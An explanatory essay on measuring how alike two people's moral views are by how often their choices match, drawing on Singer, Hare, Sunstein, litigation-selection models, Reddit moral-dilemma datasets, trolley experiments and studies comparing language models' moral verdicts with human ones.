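# Measuring moral similarity by agreement on actions instead of stated principles

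## What it means to compare moral views by actions

There is more than one way to measure how similar two people's moral views are. One can compare the principles they profess, their answers to a questionnaire, or the things they ultimately want. One can also compare only what they would do, by working out each person's choice in a range of situations and counting how often the choices match. Philosophers, legal scholars and psychologists have worked on parts of this comparison, mostly under other names. The methods can give quite different results for the same two people, and an old argument among philosophers about eating meat provides clear examples.

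### Three philosophers and a meat counter

Peter Singer, the philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation* (1975), is a utilitarian. He holds that an act is right if it does the most to increase pleasure and reduce pain, and that an animal's interests weigh as much as the similar interests of a human. He thinks these principles lead to vegetarianism, given how farmers now rear animals. The philosopher Tom Regan also thinks people ought to be vegetarians, but he argues from animal rights and denies that utilitarianism can support the duty. Singer replied to him in *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism* (1980). They disagreed about why people should be vegetarians, but both would refuse to buy pork.

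R. M. Hare, the British philosopher who taught Singer, is an example of the opposite case. Delon's *Valuing humane lives in two-level utilitarianism* describes Hare as a total act-utilitarian, someone who judges each act by the sum of well-being it produces. Hare and Singer therefore start from similar principles, and according to a description on Shortform of Gary Varner's book about Hare, Singer now says he endorses Hare's version of the theory. Yet Hare called himself only a "demi-vegetarian". He ate little or no meat at home unless he had guests, was selective about which kinds he ate, and sometimes ordered meat in a restaurant that offered no obvious alternative.

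Hare argued that a happy life, even a short one, is better for an animal than no life at all. If so, farmers who raise animals well, kill them painlessly and replace them with others can increase total well-being. Delon notes that Singer accepts this in principle, at least for animals that lack a person's sense of their own life. Singer resists it in practice because most people have to rely on ordinary commercial meat, and because he fears that a society that goes on eating animals will come to see them as things to use and will slide back into factory methods. These reasons are claims about markets and habits, so two people can share almost the same principle and still choose different meals because they expect different consequences.

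### Four things one could compare

A person's *policy* is a rule that gives the action she would take in every situation, or the probability of each action where she does not always do the same thing. She need not be able to state it. Hare's policy covers the dinner with guests and the restaurant with a limited menu, where it may give only a probability because he ate meat there occasionally. A policy also covers situations that never come up. The philosopher Cora Diamond remarked that a vegetarian like Singer should be perfectly happy to eat a lamb that a car has just hit. Singer did not deny it, and asked why anyone should find it curious. A vegetarian who thinks eating meat is always wrong would not eat the lamb, so these two vegetarians have different policies even if neither ever comes across such a lamb.

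A *stated principle* is a general moral rule or theory that a person says they accept, such as utilitarianism or the view that animals have rights. The person may not act on it. Singer's article opens with a passage in which the eighteenth-century writer Oliver Goldsmith mocks people who say they feel the utmost compassion for every creature and then eat six kinds of animal in one fricassee.

*Survey values* are a person's scores on a questionnaire about what matters to them. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme has ten basic values, including security, conformity and hedonism. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Graham, Haidt and Nosek designed in 2011, people rate how relevant various factors are to their moral judgements, for example whether someone suffered or was denied their rights. As *Differences in the Moral Foundations* (2025) explains, these ratings measure the relative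 strength of each of several "foundations" of morality. A later instrument, the Moral Foundations Vignettes, comes closer to cases by having people rate how bad particular violations are, but they still don't choose what to do.

A *terminal goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. Theorists often write it as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. Singer's terminal goal is less suffering and more pleasure. He calls vegetarianism "a means to an end rather than an end in itself," and would change his diet if it no longer served that goal. Regan's view is hard to express as a terminal goal because a right usually limits what anyone may do in pursuit of goals.

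The two pairs come out like this:

| What one compares | Singer and Regan | Singer and Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stated principles | Far apart: utility against rights | Close: both are utilitarians |
| Policies, over ordinary meals | The same, or nearly | Different at some meals |
| Terminal goals | Far apart, if Regan's view yields one at all | Nearly the same |
| Survey values | Perhaps close on suffering, less so on rights | Hard to guess: two utilitarians may differ on conformity or security |

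The last row is a guess about how the three men would have answered a questionnaire. But a questionnaire could separate two people because of beliefs that don't affect what they eat for dinner, or miss the one belief about farming that leads them to buy different food.

### What a distance needs

We need three more terms to measure how close or far apart two agents are. The *situation set* is the set of situations used to compare them, each with a weight. The *agreement rate* is the weighted share of those situations in which both agents choose the same action. The *action distance* is one minus the agreement rate, or some refinement of that measure.

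Suppose Hare ate meat at 4 of his 60 meals in a month and Singer, facing the same meals, would have eaten it at none (the numbers are invented). If every meal has equal weight and the only actions are "meat" and "no meat", the agreement rate is 56/60, or about 0.93, and the action distance is about 0.07. Now suppose those four meals were the only ones in restaurants with no obvious alternative to meat. Over those meals alone, the action distance is 1, the maximum, although neither man's views have changed.

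In mathematics, a distance must meet three conditions. The distance from anything to itself must be zero. The distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A (symmetry). The distance from A to C must be at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C (the triangle inequality). Counting the situations in which two people choose differently meets all three conditions, as long as each person always acts the same way in the same situation. To see why the triangle inequality holds, suppose that over ten equally weighted situations A and B differ in two, and B and C differ in three. Wherever A and C differ, B must differ from at least one of them, so A and C differ in at most five.

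Some reasonable-looking measures fail these tests:

- If Hare orders meat in a given restaurant with probability 0.3, then two independent evenings match with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. A raw count of mismatches puts him at distance 0.42 from himself. Comparing the probabilities, instead of single choices, removes the problem.
- *Regret*, meaning how much worse things go by one agent's own standard when another agent makes the choice, need not be symmetric. A demi-vegetarian loses little when a strict vegetarian orders for both of them. The strict vegetarian may be appalled when the roles are reversed.
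- Psychologists often report how similar two sets of survey scores are as a correlation, and one minus the correlation looks like a distance. But A's scores can correlate 0.7 with B's, and B's 0.7 with C's, while A's and C's do not correlate at all. The detour through B then has length 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and the direct route has length 1.

Two different people can be at action distance zero, which stricter definitions of a distance forbid. Singer and Regan, for example, are at distance zero over any set of situations in which they always choose alike. A distance of zero means that two people make the same choices within the set, though their reasons may differ. Philosophers call two whole theories *deontically equivalent* if they give the same verdict on every act.

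### Mill and Sunstein

The idea that people agree more in practice than in theory is much older than any attempt to measure it. John Stuart Mill expressed it in his essay "Bentham", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* dates to 1838. He wrote that happiness is too complex and indefinite an end for people to seek directly, so they pursue it through secondary ends, on which they often agree even when their ultimate standards differ. Mankind, he wrote, are "more nearly of one nature, than of one opinion about their own nature". Mill was discussing intermediate principles, which are more general than single acts, and only among "thinking persons", and he did not count how often they agreed.

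Hare's theory would explain this pattern. Because people have limited time and knowledge, Hare thinks a utilitarian does best to absorb simple rules, including strong constraints against harming persons, and to feel guilty about breaking them. Delon calls this the intuitive level of moral thinking, which people supplement with critical, explicitly utilitarian thinking when they have time. Someone who lived by such rules would usually act much like a believer in rights. But the theory allows different rules for different temperaments and societies, so it also predicts that sincere utilitarians will sometimes act differently from one another.

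Mill's passage opens *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, a lecture in which the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) considered how judges with opposed basic values manage to decide cases together. His answer was the *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people agree on a result, and perhaps on a low-level reason for it, without settling the deeper theory. For example, people can back the same law protecting endangered species because they think humans owe something to nature itself, because they care about ecological stability, or because they hope an obscure species will yield a medicine. People can likewise accept a 60 mph speed limit, and its application to a particular driver, without much of a theory of punishment. In the article that followed, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) described the general strategy as moving to something more particular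 when people disagree on an abstraction.

Sunstein's lecture also describes the reverse case, in which people agree on an abstract principle but disagree about particular cases. They agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, or favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. The shared principle hides the disagreement until somebody has to apply it. Legislators have set up whole regulatory agencies this way, by agreeing that rules must be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving others to work out what that means. The lecture also describes an intermediate type, in which people share only a mid-level principle. They might agree that government may not restrict speech without a clear and present danger, but disagree about why the principle holds and whether it protects a particular speech by the Ku Klux Klan. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*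 (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes only two kinds of agreement, those on abstract formulations and those on particular doctrines and practices.

Comparing moral views by actions means comparing what people would do or vote for, instead of the principles they state. By this measure, defenders of endangered species look more alike than the two sides of the abortion dispute do, even though the species defenders' stated principles look further apart.

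Sunstein's examples show that both patterns occur, but not how often. Many come from courts, where judges must decide many cases quickly and are under pressure to agree. Sunstein also mentions bargaining and strategic behaviour among judges, so a shared verdict may overstate how alike they are. He finds incompletely theorized agreements on both sides of the disputes over affirmative action and the death penalty, so people within each camp can agree on a result while the two camps openly disagree. One of his cases also shows that particulars can be hard to agree on. The seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission could not settle on a theory of punishment, and they had no common ranking of crimes by seriousness either. Stephen Breyer, who served on the commission, suggested asking one's friends to rank all the crimes, and was sure their lists would not match. The commission based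 its guidelines mainly on typical past sentences.

### Whether humans look morally close

Are human beings morally close together? Mill answered this question in a remark, but one might hope to answer it by measurement. The answer depends on the *comparison class*, which is the set of other agents, real or possible, against which one judges a group's closeness. To call humans a tight cluster is to say that they lie much nearer to one another than to the members of that class. The answer may also depend on how one measures moral distance, even if the comparison class is fixed.

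There is some evidence that the values a person states differ from the values their decisions express. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the two, using a questionnaire for stated values and written scenarios for decisions. The correlation was 0.41 for humans and 0.32 for language models, where 1 would be a perfect match. Correlations between different people varied widely on both tasks, so measuring by decisions did not make people look uniformly alike. A decision about a written scenario is still only a report of what one would do, and the study scored the values behind the decisions, not how often two people chose the same thing. It is therefore better evidence about whether survey values can stand in for policies (apparently not very well) than about how close the policies are to each other.

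Some philosophers will object to comparing moral views by actions. Singer holds that one should work from sound theories to practical judgements and never test the theories by the judgements, so Regan's vegetarianism does not bring Regan's theory any closer to Singer's. Yet Singer also wanted to know how much the theories differ in practice. He argued that utilitarians give animals a far higher standing than most moral theorists do, then asked whether the practices each side could justify differed just as sharply. He observed that almost all his critics already agreed with him that intensive farming causes needless distress.

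Singer, Regan and Hare agreed about farms as they were in 1980. *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (Alexander, 2018) argues that moral systems which agree in common situations diverge dramatically in extreme ones. Alexander compares this to grip strength and arm strength, which are strongly correlated, although the person with the strongest arm does not have the strongest grip. If that is right, the three philosophers would buy nearly the same things at a supermarket, but might act very differently if they could redesign all animal life.

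## Choosing the situations

An agreement rate is an average, so it depends on the mix of situations. How often Singer, Regan and Hare agree will change with how many of the situations involve shopping and how many involve redesigning animal life.

The agreement rate can change a lot with the share of hard situations in the set. Suppose Ann and Ben make the same choice in 99% of everyday situations, such as whether to return a dropped wallet, and in 50% of hard ones, such as whether to report a brother who evades tax. If 1% of the set is hard, their agreement rate is about 98.5% (0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50). If half of the set is hard, it is 74.5% (0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0.50). Two researchers could therefore report very different rates for the same two people without either making a calculation error.

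The mix of situations can also change which of two pairs looks closer. Suppose Cara and Dev agree in 95% of everyday situations, slightly less often than Ann and Ben, but in 80% of hard ones, much more often than Ann and Ben.

| Share of hard situations | Ann and Ben | Cara and Dev |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.5% | 94.9% |
| 10% | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| 20% | 89.2% | 92.0% |
| 50% | 74.5% | 87.5% |

The two pairs swap places when hard situations make up about 12% of the set. So anyone measuring moral similarity first has to decide which situations to include and how much each should count.

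### Four ways to build a set

The most direct approach is to sample daily life. Psychologists do this with ecological momentary assessment, contacting people during the day to ask what is happening to them. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, mention earlier studies that used it to examine how moral experiences affect happiness and how the presence of other people affects the importance of moral values. Those studies sorted experiences by the moral foundations, so they did not measure how often people would act alike. To get an agreement rate, researchers would have to take situations from one person's day and ask others what they would have done.

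A sample like this weights each kind of situation by how often it occurs, which is right for someone who wants to know how often two housemates will clash. But the sample contains few hard cases. If 1% of situations are hard, a sample of 1,000 includes only about ten of them, too few to say much about how two people handle them. The sample also misses situations that people avoid. For example, a vegetarian who never goes to steakhouses won't report having to choose a meal at one.

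A researcher can find hard cases faster by collecting dilemmas that people have already reported in advice columns, court records or online forums. These situations are real and detailed, and they often come with other people's verdicts. Yudkin and colleagues point out that experiments in moral psychology have often left out the relationships between the people involved. Over 80% of the dilemmas they collected from Reddit involved an identifiable relationship, such as one with a mother or a boyfriend. However, the reader usually hears only one side of the story, and people don't report a random selection of their choices.

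A third option is to write cases in which moral theories give different answers. For example, two vegetarians who otherwise eat the same meals would disagree about whether to eat Cora Diamond's lamb, which was killed by a car. The best-known cases are sacrificial dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, in which people decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. According to *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, an article about the French version of a questionnaire on utilitarian attitudes, researchers have treated a choice to sacrifice the one as utilitarian and a refusal as deontological, meaning based on moral rules such as the rule against killing. The Moral Machine experiment, in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare, also used written cases.

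Written cases can reveal a lot with few questions, and they can cover situations nobody has faced yet, where Alexander expected moral systems to diverge most. In *Sidetracked by trolleys* (2015), Kahane grants that far-fetched examples can separate moral factors that occur together in realistic ones. But he argues that sacrificial dilemmas reveal very little about utilitarian decision-making, because ordinary people who choose to sacrifice one person to save others are following everyday moral concerns that aren't utilitarian. This criticism matters less for an agreement rate, which doesn't measure people's reasons.

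A more important flaw, which Körner and Deutsch (2022) note in *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, is that the usual dilemmas confound moral principle with action and inaction. If following the rule always means doing nothing, someone who is merely reluctant to intervene will look like a firm believer in rules. Two people who differ only in that reluctance could disagree in case after case, and this would look like a broad moral disagreement. Körner and Deutsch wrote new dilemmas based on historical events, partly to let researchers examine the effect of action and inaction. In two studies with 789 participants in total, people found these dilemmas more realistic and less absurd than the common ones, and engaged with them more. That makes the answers more believable, but does not show that people would act on them.

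The last option is to weight situations by their stakes. Counting by frequency gives choosing a sandwich the same weight as deciding whether to switch off a parent's life support. Many people would say that two friends who agree on a thousand lunches but disagree about life support are further apart than that count suggests. Weighting by stakes can change the result as much as changing the mix did. Suppose that in the set where 1% of situations are hard, each hard one matters 99 times as much as an everyday one. Hard and everyday situations then have equal total weight, and Ann and Ben's agreement rate falls from 98.5% to 74.5%.

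Weighting situations by their stakes is difficult because people disagree about the stakes for the same reasons they disagree about what to do. Singer thinks a great deal of suffering depends on what people eat, while someone who thinks animals don't matter morally would say that almost nothing depends on it. Suppose the two of them choose alike in 19 of 20 situations, and the exception is whether to buy factory-farmed pork. If all 20 situations count equally, their agreement is 95%. If the pork counts ten times as much as each of the others, their agreement is 19/29, or about 66%. Singer might choose the second weighting and the other person the first, so they could sincerely report different distances from each other.

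Averaging the two people's weights would give them a single number, but it can break the triangle inequality. Suppose A and B always choose alike, and C differs from both of them in one situation. A gives that situation 0.3 of the total weight, and B and C each give it 0.1. With averaged weights, the distance from A to B is 0 and the distance from B to C is 0.1, but the distance from A to C is 0.2, which is more than the sum of the other two. Using one fixed set of weights for everyone avoids this, but it imposes somebody's view of what matters.

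### Why the cases people discuss tend to divide them

Legal scholars have studied a similar sampling problem. Most legal disputes settle before a verdict. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the disputes that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set out the model behind this claim.

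Imagine that every dispute about negligence has a place on a line. The less care the defendant took, the further to the right the case lies. The legal standard is a point on the line, and the plaintiff wins any case at or to the right of it. Both sides know the standard, but each makes some error in judging where their own case lies. Each then works out the plaintiff's chance of winning, allowing for that error. The model predicts a trial when

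P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

Here P_p is the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning, P_d is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of a settlement, and J is the damages. If the damages are $100,000 and a trial would cost $20,000 more than a settlement, the sides go to trial when their estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points.

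In a close case, the plaintiff might place the facts exactly on the legal standard, and so see a 50% chance of winning. The defendant places them one standard deviation to the left, which makes the plaintiff's chance 16%. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. In a weak case, the plaintiff might place the facts two standard deviations to the left and the defendant three. Their estimates of the plaintiff's chance are then about 2% and 0.1%. The gap is about 2 points, so they settle. The two sides disagree about the facts by the same amount in both cases, but only the close case reaches a judge. Someone who read only trial records would therefore think the law was much less certain than it is.

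According to Klerman and Lee, the claim that trials are an unrepresentative sample is true under nearly all models of litigation, and a large body of evidence supports it. Priest and Klein's more famous prediction, that under certain conditions plaintiffs tend to win about half of all trials, has much weaker support. There is also some evidence against selection. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018) found that, in data from New York, the average settlement was very close to the average judgment. This may mean that the selection effect there is small or absent, but versions of the Priest-Klein model and its rivals can also explain the data.

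Moral cases go through a similar selection. People seldom ask their friends whether it was all right not to rob a neighbour, and a philosopher would have little to say about that choice. Because easy cases drop out before anyone writes them down, a collection of dilemmas contains far more disagreement than its writers' everyday choices. The cases that remain need not all divide people evenly, just as plaintiffs need not win half their trials. For example, a person can worry for days about something that everyone else thinks was fine.

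Researchers can introduce further selection when they prepare their data. Yudkin and colleagues began with 509,230 Reddit posts and kept 369,161 after filtering and cleaning. They required at least five comments per post because posts that attract little interest are usually poor in quality, but this rule may also have removed some cases that were too obvious to argue about. For the posts that people classified by hand, the researchers took equal numbers that commenters had cleared, condemned or split over. That makes sense for training a classifier, but an agreement rate over those 5,090 posts would partly reflect the quota.

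### Blatant wrongs, everyday doubts and split verdicts

A researcher can also choose cases on which people are likely to agree. In *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*, Puryear, Kubin and colleagues (2024) chose six acts that they expected almost everyone to condemn: wrongful imprisonment, tax fraud, embezzlement, animal abuse, watching child pornography and cheating on a spouse. They asked 641 Democrats and Republicans, in a sample representative of the United States by age, gender and ethnicity, whether each act was acceptable. Fewer than 5% of conservatives and fewer than 5% of liberals accepted any given act. If exactly 5% of people accepted an act, two people picked at random would give the same answer 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), so the real rate for each of these acts is higher.

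The researchers then asked another 700 partisans to estimate these percentages. On average, they guessed that 22.77% of their political opponents accepted the acts, and 13.18% of their allies. A 50-cent bonus for accurate guesses, offered to half of the sample, made no significant difference. A person who condemns all six acts and makes the average guess therefore expects to agree with a random opponent about 77% of the time, when the true figure is above 95%. Part of the error is unrelated to politics, because people often overestimate percentages of this kind, as Puryear and colleagues acknowledge. Participants also overestimated how many of their allies accepted the acts, but by much less than they did for their opponents.

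In Scientific American's *People Overestimate Political Opponents' Immorality*, three of the researchers concluded that a common moral sense underlies disagreements about particular issues. Their survey is good evidence that partisans misjudge each other, but weaker evidence for a common moral sense, because the researchers chose the six acts for being uncontroversial. Some of the agreement may also be about words. "Wrongful" imprisonment is wrong by definition, and two people can both condemn animal abuse but disagree about whether factory farms commit it. Sunstein's example of people who agree about murder but disagree about abortion is similar. The strength of the consensus also varies between samples. In an earlier online study by the same team, 8.75% of Democrats and 11.32% of Republicans called cheating on a spouse acceptable.

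Yudkin and colleagues studied cases that fall between blatant wrongs and those that divide opinion evenly. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe something they did, or are thinking of doing, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other users reply with a verdict and usually a reason. The dataset contains 369,161 posts from April 2018 to July 2021, with about 11 million comments that gave verdicts. The researchers measured condemnation as the share of verdicts against the poster, giving more weight to comments that more users had endorsed. They left out posts about someone else's act. The average condemnation was 31%.

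That average does not show how often commenters agreed with each other. Two random commenters would agree about 57% of the time if every post had split them 31 to 69, but always if they had been unanimous on every post, condemning 31% and clearing the rest. The researchers' definition of a controversial post is more useful here. Between a third and two thirds of the verdicts on such a post go against the person who wrote it, so two random commenters give the same verdict between 50% and 56% of the time.

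The selection effect shows up in the figures for particular kinds of act. Yudkin and colleagues sorted the posts into 29 types of dilemma. Cheating in a cooperative or trusting situation drew the most condemnation of any type, but the average was only 45.3%. In Puryear and colleagues' survey, more than 95% of partisans condemned cheating on a spouse. The two categories are not the same, and the forum asks about the person as well as the act. But one would expect a large difference if people who know they have plainly cheated don't ask strangers for a verdict. Yudkin and colleagues also warn that the worst harms are probably missing from their data.

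To check whether Reddit users are unusual, the researchers also asked a sample of 510 people, matched to the US census, to describe an experience that had made them worry they were in the wrong. Types of dilemma that were common on Reddit tended to be common in this sample too (correlation 0.73), and types that drew more condemnation on Reddit also tended to get harsher judgements (0.68). This supports the idea that the forum reflects the dilemmas of Americans in general. It doesn't remove the selection effect, because the researchers asked for an experience that had caused worry.

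Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, used the same forum to test whether language models judge as people do, and reported the results by how much people disagreed. They collected posts from the second half of 2024 and had a language model rewrite them to remove traces of the forum. They kept only the 7.2% that the model never recognised as forum posts in three attempts. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma. They gave each dilemma a consensus score, from 0.5 if people split evenly to 1.0 if they all agreed. For each dilemma, they asked each of ten models for as many verdicts as there were human judgements. They then measured the gap between the share of humans and the share of a model's answers that called the behaviour acceptable.

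The models came close to the human shares when the consensus score was above 0.9, and did worse as people disagreed more. The average gap for OpenAI's models was 0.25 over all dilemmas and about 0.34 for dilemmas that split people almost evenly. On an even split, a gap of 0.34 means the model gives one verdict 84% of the time. The OpenAI models were GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini, which are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

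Some of this pattern would appear for any agent with settled opinions. If a person always gives the majority's verdict, the gap between that person and the population is 0.05 on a dilemma where 95% of people agree. On an even split it is 0.5, which is larger than the models' gap. So the result means that the models' repeated answers looked more like those of one fairly decided person than like those of a crowd. It does not mean that the models judged contested dilemmas worse than a typical person would. The agreement rate would not have revealed this, because when humans split evenly, a model matches a random human half the time whether it always condemns, always acquits or tosses a coin.

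Russo and colleagues consider the lack of variety a problem because people probably want advice most when the answer is unclear. They narrowed the gap by giving the models sets of values to reason from, drawn at random according to how often people had mentioned those values on similar topics. On the dilemmas with the least consensus, the gap was 31 percentage points for a mixed panel of models and 5 with this method. On 300 new dilemmas of all kinds, it fell from 24 points to 11.

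### Reporting consensus and contested cases separately

A sceptic could say that these problems make any agreement rate arbitrary. Sampling by frequency over-represents routine choices, weighting by stakes favours somebody's moral view, and collecting dilemmas over-represents disagreement. Giving every situation equal weight isn't neutral either, because the result depends on how one divides life into situations. A dinner could count as one choice or as one choice per dish. In Yudkin and colleagues' data, the most common of the 29 types appeared in 44.2% of posts and the rarest in 1.2%. The most common type therefore counts about 37 times as much as the rarest if each post has equal weight, but the same if each type does, and the data don't show which weighting is correct.

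Two samples from one forum can also look very different. Yudkin and colleagues found 31% condemnation on average, whereas Russo and colleagues report that 63% of the comments in their set condemned the post's author and 27% cleared them. (Russo and colleagues say they kept only those two verdicts, so their figures should add up to 100%, and one of them may be wrong.) The samples also differ in year, counting method and filtering, and it is hard to say which of these explains the gap.

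No weighting is neutral, but a researcher can avoid choosing one by reporting the agreement rate separately for consensus cases and contested cases. Two separate rates are more informative than one overall rate, because readers can use them to calculate the overall rate under any weighting. If a pair agrees on 99% of consensus cases and 50% of contested ones, the overall rate is about 98.5% when contested cases get 1% of the weight and 74.5% when they get half. Separate rates also show which comparisons depend on the weights. If one pair agrees more often than another on both kinds of case, it is closer under any weighting. Ann and Ben agree more often than Cara and Dev on consensus cases but less often on contested ones, so which pair is closer depends on how much the contested cases count.

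This solution still requires a line between the two kinds of case. Yudkin and colleagues drew it at two thirds, so a post that 70% of commenters condemned would count as condemned, not controversial. Russo and colleagues used several narrow bands of consensus, which lets readers see how results change across bands. How cases are sorted also depends on whose opinions the researcher uses. It is better to sort them with one group of people and measure agreement in another, because otherwise chance splits in a small group will make some cases look contested when they aren't.

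Using contested cases can also make the result circular. If cases count as contested because they split the population evenly, random pairs of people will agree on about half of them by definition, so measuring that rate adds no information. Contested cases can still show which people agree with each other. Suppose a population has two parties of equal size, and 95% of one party would report a colleague for some offence while 95% of the other would keep quiet. Two members of the same party agree 90.5% of the time, and members of different parties agree only 9.5% of the time. If both parties were instead split evenly, every kind of pair would agree half the time. The overall agreement rate is 50% in both populations, even though the parties differ from each other only in the first.

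None of these three studies can be used to estimate what share of cases in ordinary life are contested. Puryear and colleagues picked acts that nearly everyone condemns, and both Reddit studies began with people who were already in doubt. To estimate the share, someone would have to sample ordinary choices, including those made without hesitation, and ask other people what they would have done.

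## Deciding what counts as the same action

A researcher comparing what two people did in the same situations has to decide which of their choices match. If one person lends a friend money and another gives her advice, the researcher could count these as the same action or as different ones. Researchers call the rules for deciding this a coding scheme, and these rules can change an agreement rate as much as the choice of situations can.

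Ruth and Sam, an invented pair, are neighbours with one child each. The table shows what they do in ten situations of equal weight.

| Situation | Ruth | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| A friend can't pay the rent (4 times) | Gives money every time | Gives money once and advice twice, and refuses once |
| Both neighbours' children want a spare concert ticket (2 times) | Gives it to her child | Gives it to his child |
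| A customer pays in cash (4 times) | Declares it for tax | Declares it for tax, because he fears an audit |

Ruth and Sam both think that people should help a friend who can't pay the rent, and that either money or advice will do. Both think a parent may give a spare ticket to their own child or toss a coin for it. Ruth thinks everyone has a duty to declare cash income, while Sam thinks declaring it and keeping quiet are equally fine.

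Suppose the researcher records only whether each person helps the friend, whether they favour their own child, and whether they declare the cash. Ruth and Sam then differ only when Sam refuses to help his friend, so their agreement rate is 90%.

### Judgements, predictions and behaviour

That 90% is based on what Ruth and Sam did. If the researcher had asked whether it is right to help the friend, to give your own child the ticket and to declare the cash, both would have answered yes every time, and the rate would have been 100%. It might also have been 100% if the researcher had asked them to predict their own choices, because Sam may not have expected to turn a friend away.

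Most research on moral choice uses judgements or predictions because researchers can't stage real trolley accidents. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested how well such answers match behaviour. They gave students ten trolley-style dilemmas and asked how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person to save several. One to two weeks later, each student came to a laboratory and saw two cages connected to a shock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send the current to the single mouse, but the machine gave no shocks either way.

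Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16% let the five mice take the shock. Another 83 students only read a description of the choice, and 34% of them said they would let the five take it. Two random students from the real experiment would choose alike 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), compared with 55% for two who only imagined it (0.66² + 0.34²). Measured agreement in this dilemma was therefore higher when the researchers recorded what students did instead of what they said they would do.

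The researchers also checked whether the earlier ratings predicted the choice about the mice. Students who had rated sacrifice as more appropriate were more likely to say they would press the button (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no relationship). For students who faced the real choice, the odds ratio was 1.35, which was not statistically significant. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour. But only about 31 students refused to press the real button, so there was little data for detecting a relationship. An effect can also be significant in one group and not in another even when the groups don't really differ. In a commentary, Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the data using the students' ratings of both sacrificing and refusing to sacrifice. The odds ratio for the real choice rose to 1.62, just short of significance on the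 usual test (p = 0.063). A weak relationship therefore seems more likely than none.

It is also unclear how real the choice seemed. Students said afterwards that they had been 55% sure, on average, that no mouse would get a shock. Only 12 were completely sure, most students felt very uncomfortable, and the results did not change when the researchers left out the sceptics. Still, for many students the dilemma was somewhere between real and imagined.

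Later studies have found a clearer relationship. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn and colleagues replaced the mice with people and used real shocks. The 794 participants could let two people receive a painful shock or direct it to a third person instead. According to the abstract, participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what they did, but Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

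Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, used money instead of pain. His 301 participants, who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier, decided which of two groups would lose their one-dollar bonuses. Those who had always chosen the smaller loss in the hypothetical dilemmas were about 13 percentage points more likely to do so with real money, after adjustment for age, sex and some other traits. That is notable after so long a gap, although a dollar is a small stake. These studies suggest that hypothetical answers carry some information about behaviour, but too little to replace observing behaviour when comparing two particular people.

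The gap can be much larger when people have something to gain. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each of 20 people £20 and told them that another volunteer was about to receive 20 electric shocks. For each shock, they could spend part of £1 to weaken it or the full £1 to prevent it. They would keep whatever they didn't spend, multiplied by a random number of up to ten. They watched the results on a video feed that they thought was live but was actually recorded. On average they kept £12.52 of the £20. Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said they would keep an average of £1.53. When the researchers described both versions to 88 other people, 74% expected people to behave better when the shocks were real.

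Part of that gap may come from differences between the two versions. The people who made real choices thought they had joined a study of economic decisions, and they made 20 separate choices, while the others answered a single question about the whole £20. In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues brought hypothetical answers closer to real behaviour by adding context to the description.

The gap between hypothetical answers and behaviour differs between experiments, so no simple correction can turn those answers into behaviour. In the mouse experiment, people were more willing to harm one mouse to spare five than the hypothetical answers suggested. In the money experiment, they were more willing to let someone suffer for their own profit. A researcher should therefore never compare one person's behaviour with another person's predictions. Everyone who made real choices in the money experiment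 kept some of the £20, but only 7% of those who imagined it said they would keep any. If the only question is whether someone kept any money, two people from the real version always match, and two from the imagined version match 87% of the time. One person from each would match only 7% of the time, and it would be wrong to conclude from this that the two groups had opposite morals.

Researchers can ask a language model separately for its judgement, prediction and decision about the same case. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, short descriptions of someone who witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud. The crimes ranged from minor to critical, and the culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. Each prompt ended by asking whether it is right to report the crime, whether people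 do report it, or whether "you" report it. There were 432 prompts for each question.

On average, the models answered yes more than 90% of the time when asked what is right and when asked what they would do, but only about half the time when asked what people do. If two sets of answers each contain at least 90% yeses, they differ in at most 20% of cases, so the models' decisions matched their moral judgements at least 80% of the time, but matched their predictions about people at most about 60% of the time.

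A model that answers yes to "Do you report it?" has not reported anyone, so the researchers recorded a prediction at best. They also mixed up judgement and behaviour when they tested the models' predictions about people. They compared these predictions with four human annotators' answers about whether someone *should* report each crime, so the close match doesn't show that the models know how often people report crimes.

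### How finely to describe an act

In the four rent situations, Ruth always gave her friend money, while Sam gave money once and advice twice. If "helps" covers both money and advice, Ruth and Sam match in three of the four. If money and advice are different actions, Ruth and Sam match in only one, and their overall agreement rate falls from 90% to 70%.

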